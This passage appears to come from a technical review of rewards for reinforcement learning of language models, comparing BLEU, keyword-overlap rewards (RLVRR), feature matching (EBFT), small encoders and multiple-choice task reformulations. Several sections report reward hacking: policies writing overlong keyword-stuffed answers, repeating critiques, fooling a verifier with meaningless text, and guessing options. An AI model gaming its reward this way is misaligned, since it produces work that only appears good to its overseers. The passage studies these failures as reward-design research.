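| Log-probability with token credit | 34.0 | 37.0 |

Replacing the binary reward with the model's log-probability of the reference made no difference in mathematics and science and added 1.8 points in general knowledge. The binary reward required a match with the reference, so the gain in general knowledge may partly come from correct answers that didn't match.

The evidence for token credit is weaker. More than half of its 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC, a set of 40 problems of which the policy solved four more. The gain also depends on the 10% setting. At 5%, 20% and 40%, the general-knowledge score was between 34.0 and 35.0, below the 36.4 the policy reached without token credit.

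### What the method saves

A reference-probability reward saves the memory a second model would need and the time spent generating verdicts. It also removes one way for the policy to exploit the reward. Huang and colleagues' small fine-tuned verifier accepted meaningless text, but VeriFree rewards such text only if it makes the policy more likely to write the reference. The mean probability gives a weaker guarantee because predictable words in the reference can contribute most of the reward.

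The policy still has to compute the probability of the reference after every rollout. This usually means running the prompt and the reasoning through the policy again, since that probability depends on both. By the earlier count of operations, the extra pass adds about 25% to the computation if the reference is short. A small verifier that is given only the final answer can add less. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that processes 500 tokens adds under 3% for a 7-billion-parameter policy with 1,000-token rollouts.

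The extra pass adds less to the elapsed time, because the policy processes existing text without generating more. *NOVER* reports that scoring takes about 5% of training time, close to the 6.43% that Jiang and colleagues measured for RLPR. *GeneralThinker* needs two extra passes per rollout. Gurung and Lapata score chapters with the frozen copy of the model that their training system already keeps in memory. They compute each chapter's perplexity without a plan only once, before training starts.

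## Can word overlap or text features replace the verifier?

A program can also compute a reward without a verdict or a probability, either by counting the words that a rollout shares with the reference or by using a small network to turn both texts into vectors and comparing them.

### Counting shared word sequences

BLEU, a measure designed to grade machine translation, checks how many of a rollout's word sequences also occur in the reference. It computes the matching share for single words (p₁) and for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines them:

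BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The brevity penalty stops a policy from scoring well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference. It is 1 if the rollout is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − reference length ÷ rollout length) otherwise.

Take the earlier reference sentence, "Water therefore boils at a lower temperature in the mountains", and ignore capitals and punctuation:

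| Rollout | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water therefore boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| So the boiling point of water is lower at high altitude. | 4/11 | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The false sentence scores much higher because it changes only one word, while the correct paraphrase shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Implementations often smooth the formula, which lifts the paraphrase slightly above zero but still leaves it below the false sentence. Extra references help somewhat because BLEU counts a sequence that occurs in any of them.

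### BLEU as a reward

BLEU does better on whole responses than this example suggests. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot responses from a public website where users had picked the better one. With responses from five strong models as references, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer response agreed with them 65.1% of the time, and a 27-billion-parameter discriminative reward model did so 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction says 75.6%). With a single reference, BLEU's agreement was over 72% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference and 60.9% when a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did.

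One example suggests why BLEU can favor the better response. A user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better response had the same correct figure and language headings as the reference, so its BLEU score was higher. Agreement was poor in mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They chose the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU. The table gives average scores on four chat tests, graded by GPT-4.1-mini. The Llama model had some fine-tuning before these runs.

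| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 25.8 | 35.3 | – |
| BLEU | 33.8 | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| Discriminative reward model (8B) | 36.2 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 32.2 | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 37.7 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model. Two annotators rated the BLEU-trained 7-billion-parameter policy's responses at least as good as those of the policy trained with the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same references, which requires no rollouts, beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. BLEU training produced more factual responses than fine-tuning on two of three sets of questions, but that comparison seems to use the weaker, one-pass version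 of fine-tuning.

The choice of prompts and references also mattered. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, the last of which was below its score before training. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached only 34.6. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty may have distorted the reward.

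### Keywords instead of whole sentences

Jiang and colleagues at Huawei argue that BLEU misses the content people care about. They propose an alternative called reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), which uses a language model to prepare each prompt before training and only small programs once training starts.

GPT-4o-mini reads the question and lists the key points that a response should cover. For each key point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program searches the rollout for these keywords and writes them down in order, including repeats. It does the same for the reference and compares the two lists:

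content reward for a key point = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. Each prompt has three references, and the score for each key point is its best match among them. The content reward for the whole rollout is the average of these scores.

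Suppose a user asks why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, and the only reference is "Air pressure falls with altitude, which lowers the boiling point of water. Pasta sits in cooler water and needs more time." The key point about boiling has the keywords "air pressure", "altitude" and "boiling point", and the one about cooking has "cooler water" and "more time".

| Rollout | Boiling | Cooking | Content reward |
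|---|---|---|---|
| At high altitude, air pressure is low, which reduces the boiling point. Pasta in cooler water cooks slowly. | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| Air pressure rises with altitude, which raises the boiling point. Pasta sits in cooler water and needs more time. | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1 |
| The five keywords in order, with nothing else | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1 |
| The same list three times | 3/9 | 2/6 | 0.33 |

The first rollout is correct but loses credit for mentioning altitude before air pressure and for writing "cooks slowly" instead of "more time". The second has the physics backwards and gets full marks.

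The other half of the reward is for style. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six short Python programs that check features such as length, number of paragraphs, headings and lists against the reference. The checks have weights that add up to 1. If the first rollout in the table passed checks whose weights total 0.8, its total reward would be the average of 0.58 and 0.8, or 0.69.

Preparing 10,000 prompts, including two extra references for each, cost $21.36. This isn't obviously cheaper than a judge, since GPT-4o-mini could judge all 80,000 rollouts in the same run for about $17 by the earlier estimate. But the preparation cost stays the same if the policy generates more rollouts per prompt or training repeats the prompts, while the judge would cost about $136 with 64 rollouts per prompt instead of eight. Running the programs added less than 1% to the time per training step.

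### RLVRR against other rewards

The table shows average scores on five tests of open-ended responses. The Qwen models had only been pre-trained, while the Llama model was Meta's finished chat version.

| Training | Prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 10,000 | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
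| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| RLPR | 10,000 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Generative judge | 10,000 | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Discriminative reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR has the highest average for all three models. One of the five tests uses a scale of 1 to 10 and the others use percentages, so that test hardly affects the averages.

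The generative judge was again GPT-4o-mini with a rubric, so we can't infer from this result how RLVRR would compare with a generative verifier that reads a long response beside a long reference. A stronger judge might also have done better.

Much of RLVRR's lead comes from style. Without the style checks, the 3-billion-parameter policy scored 28.3, the same as with the generative judge. A language model graded at least part of four of the five tests, and it may have given higher scores for the same formatting that the style checks reward. Content still matters more, since the score dropped to 18.1 without the content reward. The choice of keywords also matters, since the policy scored 27.0 when a program picked them at random from the reference.

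Fine-tuning on ten times as many references came within 0.6 points of RLVRR on the smallest model and 1.3 on the 7-billion-parameter one. It needs no rollouts, but it lowered the smallest model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 66.8% to 60.4%, while RLVRR raised it to 67.9%. RLVRR also combined well with ordinary RLVR. A policy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 open-ended prompts matched the mathematics score (51.9%) of one trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, and scored 30.7 on the open-ended tests, compared with 22.6 for the mathematics-only policy.

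BLEU did much worse here than in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where it nearly matched a reward model. One reason may be that Jiang and colleagues picked their prompts at random, which had lowered scores by almost five points in Chang and colleagues' smaller runs. The starting model also seems to matter, since BLEU greatly improved the untuned Qwen models but made the Llama chat model slightly worse. Copying the wording of good responses can teach an untuned model how to answer a user, which a chat model can already do.

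### Can a policy game the keywords?

A policy can exploit a carelessly designed overlap reward. Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler content reward, the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the rollout. The policy learned to write extremely long responses that covered as many keywords as possible, and its average score was 17.8, slightly worse than with no content reward. Dividing by the longer list partly fixes this, because every repeated keyword lowers the reward.

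A similar fix eventually failed in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a generative reward model to write critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward measured only how many of the points in the human critiques the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Switching to F1, which also penalises surplus points, worked for a while, but later in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques kept rising while its reward for correct judgments fell.

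RLVRR's formula penalises repetition, but it gives full marks to a bare list of keywords and to a wrong explanation that contains them. The style checks should catch the bare list, but nothing in RLVRR checks whether the sentences around the keywords are true. The policy never sees the keywords, so it can't copy them and has to write text in which they are likely to occur. That text will usually be a decent answer, at least early in training.

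Jiang and colleagues saw no sign of reward gaming with the full formula. Response lengths rose at first, then fell and settled, whereas they kept rising with the discriminative reward model. But the run was a single pass through 10,000 prompts. Gaming might still appear in a longer run, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also seemed sound at first.

### Matching features

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, or EBFT, doesn't look at words at all. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, copy the policy before training and freeze the copy. The frozen network reads the context followed by a completion, and the researchers record its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. These numbers are the text's features. Training tries to minimise

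loss = average of ‖mean features of the rollouts − features of the real completion‖²

where the bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. This leads to a reward for each rollout:

reward = 2 × similarity to the real completion − 2 × average similarity to the other rollouts

Similarity is the dot product of two lists of features. The subtracted part penalizes the policy for writing the same thing every time, which counters the bias of match verdicts towards the most common continuation.

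In the earlier example, authors split 60–40 between the boiling point and Everest. Suppose two texts have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same subject and 0 otherwise. If the policy always writes about the boiling point, its rollouts get an average reward of 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 1, or −0.8. A rare rollout about Everest would average 2 × 0.4 − 0, or +0.8, so training makes Everest more common. Once the policy reaches the authors' 60–40 split, both kinds of rollout average 0 and the split stops changing. The experiments rescaled the reward to keep a few strong features from dominating, so the balance would be only approximate in practice.

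Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on code and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on translation. RLVR used unit tests as its reward for coding and BLEU for translation. The coding columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the last column gives COMET, a neural network's rating of translation quality, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Coding questions, one attempt | Coding questions, best of 16 | Raw code, one attempt | Translation |
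|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 48.3 | 72.8 | 50.4 | 71.7 |
| RLVR | 53.5 | 75.2 | – | 69.7 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 77.1 | 54.8 | 72.5 |

EBFT did about as well as RLVR in coding without running any tests. It also worked on raw code from GitHub, which has no tests. EBFT's lead over RLVR is small and depends on the set-up. When RLVR started from a fine-tuned model and each method sampled answers at random, RLVR solved 52.9% of the problems per attempt and EBFT solved 51.0% or less.

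In a translation experiment that started from a fine-tuned model, the policy trained with BLEU as its reward scored higher on BLEU than the EBFT policy (19.5 against 18.5) but lower on COMET (72.4 against 73.4).

EBFT also made the policy better at predicting real text. On held-out coding solutions, the average negative log-probability per token fell from 0.338 before training to 0.289 with fine-tuning and 0.207 with EBFT, but rose to 0.774 with RLVR. EBFT's advantage over fine-tuning is surprising because fine-tuning trains the policy to minimize this quantity. EBFT usually includes a little ordinary next-token training, but it beat fine-tuning even without any.

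We don't know why the features work. A frozen network with random weights did only modestly worse than the trained copy, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both results would be surprising if the reward depended mainly on understanding the text.

The largest policy had 7 billion parameters. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from about 55% to 69%. Training rollouts were only eight tokens long, although the gains carried over to longer completions. EBFT is slower per update than fine-tuning, and the comparison matched the methods on passes through the data, not on compute. The frozen copy must also process every rollout, which adds roughly 25% to the policy's computation by the earlier count. The experiments used code and translation, which leave much less freedom than essays or advice, so the results may not carry over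 to more open-ended writing.

A related method trains the judge during the run instead of freezing it. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge is given a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference rather than one the policy wrote. That probability is the reward. The judge keeps learning from the policy's new answers, so it may correct mistakes that the policy exploits. On integer multiplication, this method matched training with a correct checker, using judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It doesn't need a verifier's verdict, but it still needs a second language model, which now has to be trained as well.

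### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers without generating any text. Some have only a few hundred million parameters.

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used an encoder with 600 million parameters to train a model that explains answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. The encoder converted the model's explanation and a tutor's explanation each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the reward depended on how closely the two embeddings pointed in the same direction. Explanations in this field have fairly similar embeddings, so the researchers subtracted the similarity to an average text and multiplied the difference by four. The model also received separate rewards for choosing the right answer and following the format.

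Three language models then compared the trained policies' explanations, and the researchers computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The policy trained with embeddings scored 1554, compared with 1507 for the one trained with ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure based on the longest common subsequence, and 1481 for the one trained with a language-model judge. The 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons. The three policies were equally accurate on a separate set of reasoning questions, at about 58%. Pappone and colleagues concede that a policy might game the similarity reward. The separate reward for the right answer gives some protection here, but training on essays would lack that protection.

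An encoder can also learn to predict a rating, since similarity isn't the same as quality. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 150-million-parameter encoder called PrefBERT on 19,000 responses rated from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads the reference and the rollout together and outputs a reward between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model with four different rewards. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words.

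| Reward | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |
| Discriminative reward model (3B) | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |

Training with the reward model, which doesn't see the reference, made the policy write extremely long responses. GPT-4 rated these responses highest, but people rated them below those of the untrained model. PrefBERT improved both ratings with a twentieth of the parameters. The order is clear even though the human ratings come from four of the researchers and only 150 prompts, and the 51.0% can't be a plain average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (60%, 55% and 55%).

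Using ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward lowered GPT-4's ratings of the model's output but barely changed human ratings. This is consistent with BLEU's effect on the Llama chat model in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. When Chang and colleagues started from a model that had only been pre-trained, BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU.

For short answers, an encoder can replace the verifier. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a 210-million-parameter encoder in about 20 GPU-hours, on about a million question, answer and reference triplets labelled by a larger model. On competition mathematics, the encoder's verdicts matched the larger model's labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 73.3% for rules. The encoder also matched the labels more often than Qwen3 on two sets of reading questions used in its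 training (90.8% against 86.3%, and 89.3% against 81.1%), but slightly less often on a third set that wasn't (88.2% against 89.5%).

The encoder takes about 0.2 seconds per verdict on a laptop processor. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built it to grade finished models and didn't use it as a reward, so nobody has seen how well it holds up when a policy is trained against it for thousands of updates.

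## Can open-ended text be turned into tasks with exact answers?

Training needs a generative verifier only when the policy can word a correct answer in many ways. Developers can instead change the task so that the answer is a single token, a letter, or a list of letters, which a program can check with almost no compute. A language model may still have to prepare the tasks, but it does so once, before training, rather than judging every rollout.

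### Naming the next token

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), the byte-matching method from Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, the policy reads the start of a document, reasons, and then predicts the next token. A program compares the prediction with the real text and, unlike Li and colleagues' verifier, accepts only an exact match. This still rejects sensible answers. In one RPT example, the text begins "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size", so a policy that answered "magnitude" would get no reward.

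Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. Each of the 1,000 steps used eight rollouts for each of 256 positions in the text, so the program made about 2 million comparisons. The table shows the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly. Even the easy positions exclude tokens the model could already predict with confidence.

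| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no reasoning | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Before training, with reasoning | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After RPT, with reasoning | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Reasoning before predicting made the untrained model far worse at this task. After training, the model with reasoning scored only 3 to 4 points higher than the original model did without reasoning, and it could write thousands of tokens to predict one. Its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. These are early results from one model and mostly mathematical text. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), which proposes a competing method, retested RPT and found that it did not substantially outperform its base model at predicting tokens.

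### Most tokens teach little

Under GRPO, a token provides a training signal only if some rollouts predict it and others don't. If each of eight rollouts is right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% for a token that the policy gets right half the time, but only 8% for one that it gets right 99% of the time. Many tokens in ordinary text, such as the end of a common phrase, are of the second kind.

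*LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains only on the tokens with the highest entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The method is for looped language models, which reason by running the same layers several times before writing a token. Its reward is a gain in log-probability, as in *RLP*, minus a penalty for extra loops, so the experiments test the choice of tokens but not exact matching.

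Training on all tokens instead lowered accuracy on hard tokens only slightly, from 34.8% to 34.5%. Selecting tokens should matter more for RPT, which generates eight chains of thought for every token it trains on.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues also compared LoopRPT with ordinary training on the same data for the same number of steps. Their 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 34.4% on hard tokens at the start, 35.2% after ordinary training and 37.2% after LoopRPT. GRPO with rewards for output tokens lowered the hard-token score to 33.0% and cut the score on grade-school mathematics from 81.8% to 6.6%. The researchers attribute this failure to how hard it is to work out which loops to credit, so it may not occur in models without loops.

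### Choosing a hidden passage

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, hide a passage of a text and show it to the policy among several wrong ones.

To make a task, GPT-5 replaces several consecutive steps of reasoning in a text with a marker. It then writes at least ten wrong options that are plausible and similar to the hidden passage in length and style. The policy receives the text with the gap and nine shuffled options, reasons, and answers with a letter. In one example, from a textbook explanation of the reaction between ammonia and copper sulfate, the hidden passage is the reaction of ammonia with water, which produces hydroxide ions. One wrong option has oxide ions instead.

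This avoids the problem of many valid continuations. If the options for the earlier text about boiling water are that water boils at a lower, higher or unchanged temperature in the mountains, the policy only has to pick the true one.

Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 tasks from material that RLVR usually leaves out, including mathematical proofs, coding problems without tests and textbook questions with long answers. For messier web pages, GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage, and returned nothing if there was none. The researchers then dropped the web tasks that the policy solved in all 16 attempts.

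They also tried an open-ended version, in which the policy wrote the missing passage and a language model judged it. On over 83% of the mathematics tasks, every attempt failed, largely because the policy solved the whole problem instead of writing only the missing passage. Fine-tuning on the format, like Li and colleagues' cold start, might have helped.

### Guessing and elimination

If every rollout that fails to work out the answer guesses at random among k options, the false-positive rate is 1/k. The program never rejects the right letter, so J is 1 − 1/k. The last column is for the case where a quarter of rollouts work out the answer.

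| Options | False-positive rate | J | Share of rewarded rollouts that guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 60% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 9 | 11% | 0.89 | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 23% |

Guessing is the biggest problem on hard multiple-choice questions. If none of eight rollouts works out the answer, at least one still guesses correctly in 90% of groups when the question has four options, and in 57% when it has ten.

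Elimination is more worrying than random guessing because the policy can learn it. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, combine the two in one formula:

chance of the right option after flawed reasoning = (1 − λ) × s + λ ÷ k

Here λ is how often the policy guesses at random, and s is its chance of choosing the right option the rest of the time, perhaps because the others are obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, the policy has a 42.5% chance of choosing the right option out of four and a 35% chance out of ten. Adding options reduces only the second term, so the wrong options also have to be convincing.

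Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with two options and tested them on questions with ten. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.2% when trained with the wrong option it chose most often, and 49.4% when trained with the one it chose least often. The corresponding scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model were 47.0% and 39.9%. In a separate check of sampled responses, the share that chose the right option despite flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten.

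The researchers then had a language model replace weak options over seven rounds. For 4.4% of the questions, it wrote at least one "wrong" option that was right, such as "thiamine" where the answer was "vitamin B1". Generative verifiers solve the same problem of equivalent answers, but here a language model has to check each option only once. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5's mathematics, coding and science tasks without further processing, so some may have two right answers.

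### New tasks for models that had stopped improving

Lu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already received over 20,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning. Only about 25% of its 136,000 training questions still produced a mix of right and wrong rollouts, compared with about 70% of the new tasks. Another 1,100 H100-hours of training on the old questions improved the model by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. With the new tasks added, the gains were 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points, respectively.

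The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stopped improving much sooner:

| Test | Before training | 333 steps on old questions | 156 more steps on old questions | 270 more steps with new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Coding | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Instruction following | 72.4 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

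The models in the last two columns were both trained further from the 333-step model, but for different numbers of steps. Some of the gain must also come simply from having fresh questions. Another source of fresh questions, a set of programs that generate puzzles, helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model greatly in mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science, where such programs are hard to write.

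For cybersecurity, where no public RLVR data existed, Lu and colleagues made about 180,000 tasks, mainly from web pages. After 100 training steps, the same Qwen3 model's average on three tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. More than three quarters of that gain came from CTI-MCQ, a test on security threats that is multiple-choice, like the training tasks.

In *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) made similar tasks with the open model GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5. They compared policies trained on general reasoning data with policies also trained on the new tasks. In English, adding the tasks raised one 3-billion-parameter model's cybersecurity score by 2.1 points. In medicine, it raised a Llama model's score by 5.0 points but a Qwen model's by only 0.8.

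### Putting paragraphs back in order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, need no language model even to prepare the data. A program removes between two and eight paragraphs from a long document and shuffles them, and the policy has to say which paragraph goes in which gap. A perfect answer earns 1. Any other answer that uses each paragraph exactly once earns

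partial credit = paragraphs in the right gap ÷ paragraphs removed

If the right order is B, A, D, C, the answer B, A, C, D scores 0.5. The answer A, D, C, B scores 0, although paragraphs A, D and C follow one another correctly.

With all-or-nothing rewards, a random guess almost never gets a reward. A random order of four paragraphs is right once in 24 attempts, and a random order of eight once in 40,320. But a policy that can't yet do the task would also almost never get a reward. With partial credit, a random order gets an average reward of 1/4 for four paragraphs and 1/8 for eight, the same as guessing among four or eight options.

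Xiao and colleagues compared the two rewards on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. The two rewards worked about equally well for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the all-or-nothing reward did much worse for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers suspect that training became unstable because the model was rarely rewarded.

With partial credit and 14,000 documents, Llama's RULER score rose from 58.8% to 67.1% and Qwen's from 68.9% to 72.2%. Ordinary training on the same documents made both models significantly worse, perhaps partly because it damaged their ability to follow instructions. Varying the difficulty also mattered, since Qwen fell to about 65% in smaller runs that always removed the same number of paragraphs.

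### Choosing is not writing

A policy can learn to recognise a good passage without learning to write one. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) points out that a model can often solve a multiple-choice question just by evaluating the options. In its experiments, training only on open-ended questions gave results 1.21% better than training on a mix of formats.

The evidence from *Golden Goose* is more favourable because most of its tests require the policy to produce an answer or a program. But the policy also kept training on the old questions, which may have preserved that skill. Park and colleagues drew 40% of their training prompts from general data to preserve it, and found training less stable with the hidden-passage tasks alone.

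Guo and colleagues found that, when training on medical questions, keeping and improving the answer options led to a higher average score than removing them and asking for short answers (42.6% against 40.8% for Qwen2, and 51.9% against 50.5% for Llama). However, most of the tests were multiple-choice. On PubMedQA, which the researchers treat as a short-answer test, Qwen2 scored higher after training with options (74.0% against 72.0%) and Llama scored slightly lower (77.6% against 78.3%).

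None of these comparisons measures whether a policy writes better essays or advice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) gets closer by having the policy choose the better of two responses to a prompt. This still trains the policy to judge rather than write, and a random guess is right half the time.

*ARES* (2026) instead turns documents into 100,000 questions with reference answers and weighted criteria, so the policy writes full responses. It outperformed reinforcement learning with binary rewards, and the gains were especially large in healthcare (6.4) and instruction following (15.5). But scoring free text against written criteria normally requires a judge for every rollout.

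### Paying once

Making a task in advance is cheaper than using a verifier if

cost of making the task < rollouts per prompt × passes through the data × cost of a verdict

A task used for eight rollouts in each of two passes replaces 16 verdicts. Making a task takes more compute than giving a verdict, since the model has to write ten or more wrong passages instead of a label. The choice of model can affect the cost even more. Claude Opus 4.6 was roughly 300 times as expensive as Gemma 4 26B in Plesner and colleagues' study, and if a task cost 300 times as much as a verdict, it would take 300 rollouts to recover the expense. Lu and colleagues don't report what they paid for GPT-5, but other developers can reuse their tasks, whereas verdicts on one policy's rollouts are of little use for training another.

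Writing the wrong options may not require an expensive model, since Guo and colleagues got about equally good results when the policy wrote its own. A 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 hours to write them for all seven rounds, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

Filtering can take more compute than writing the tasks. Park and colleagues had each policy attempt every task eight times, then dropped the tasks it always solved and those with the shortest responses. In cybersecurity, this took about 1.66 million attempts and left 43,705 of 207,048 tasks. Two passes through the remaining tasks, with 16 rollouts per task in each pass, take about 1.4 million rollouts, fewer than the filtering required.

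Exact answers also don't reduce the compute needed for the policy's rollouts. Each of Park and colleagues' training runs took about 2,500 H100-hours. At the earlier estimate of 0.12 seconds per call, 1.4 million verdicts would have added only about 47 hours, or 2%. In a run like this, reliability is a better reason to use exact answers than saving compute. The policy may earn a reward by guessing the right letter, but it can't earn one with the empty or meaningless text that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier.
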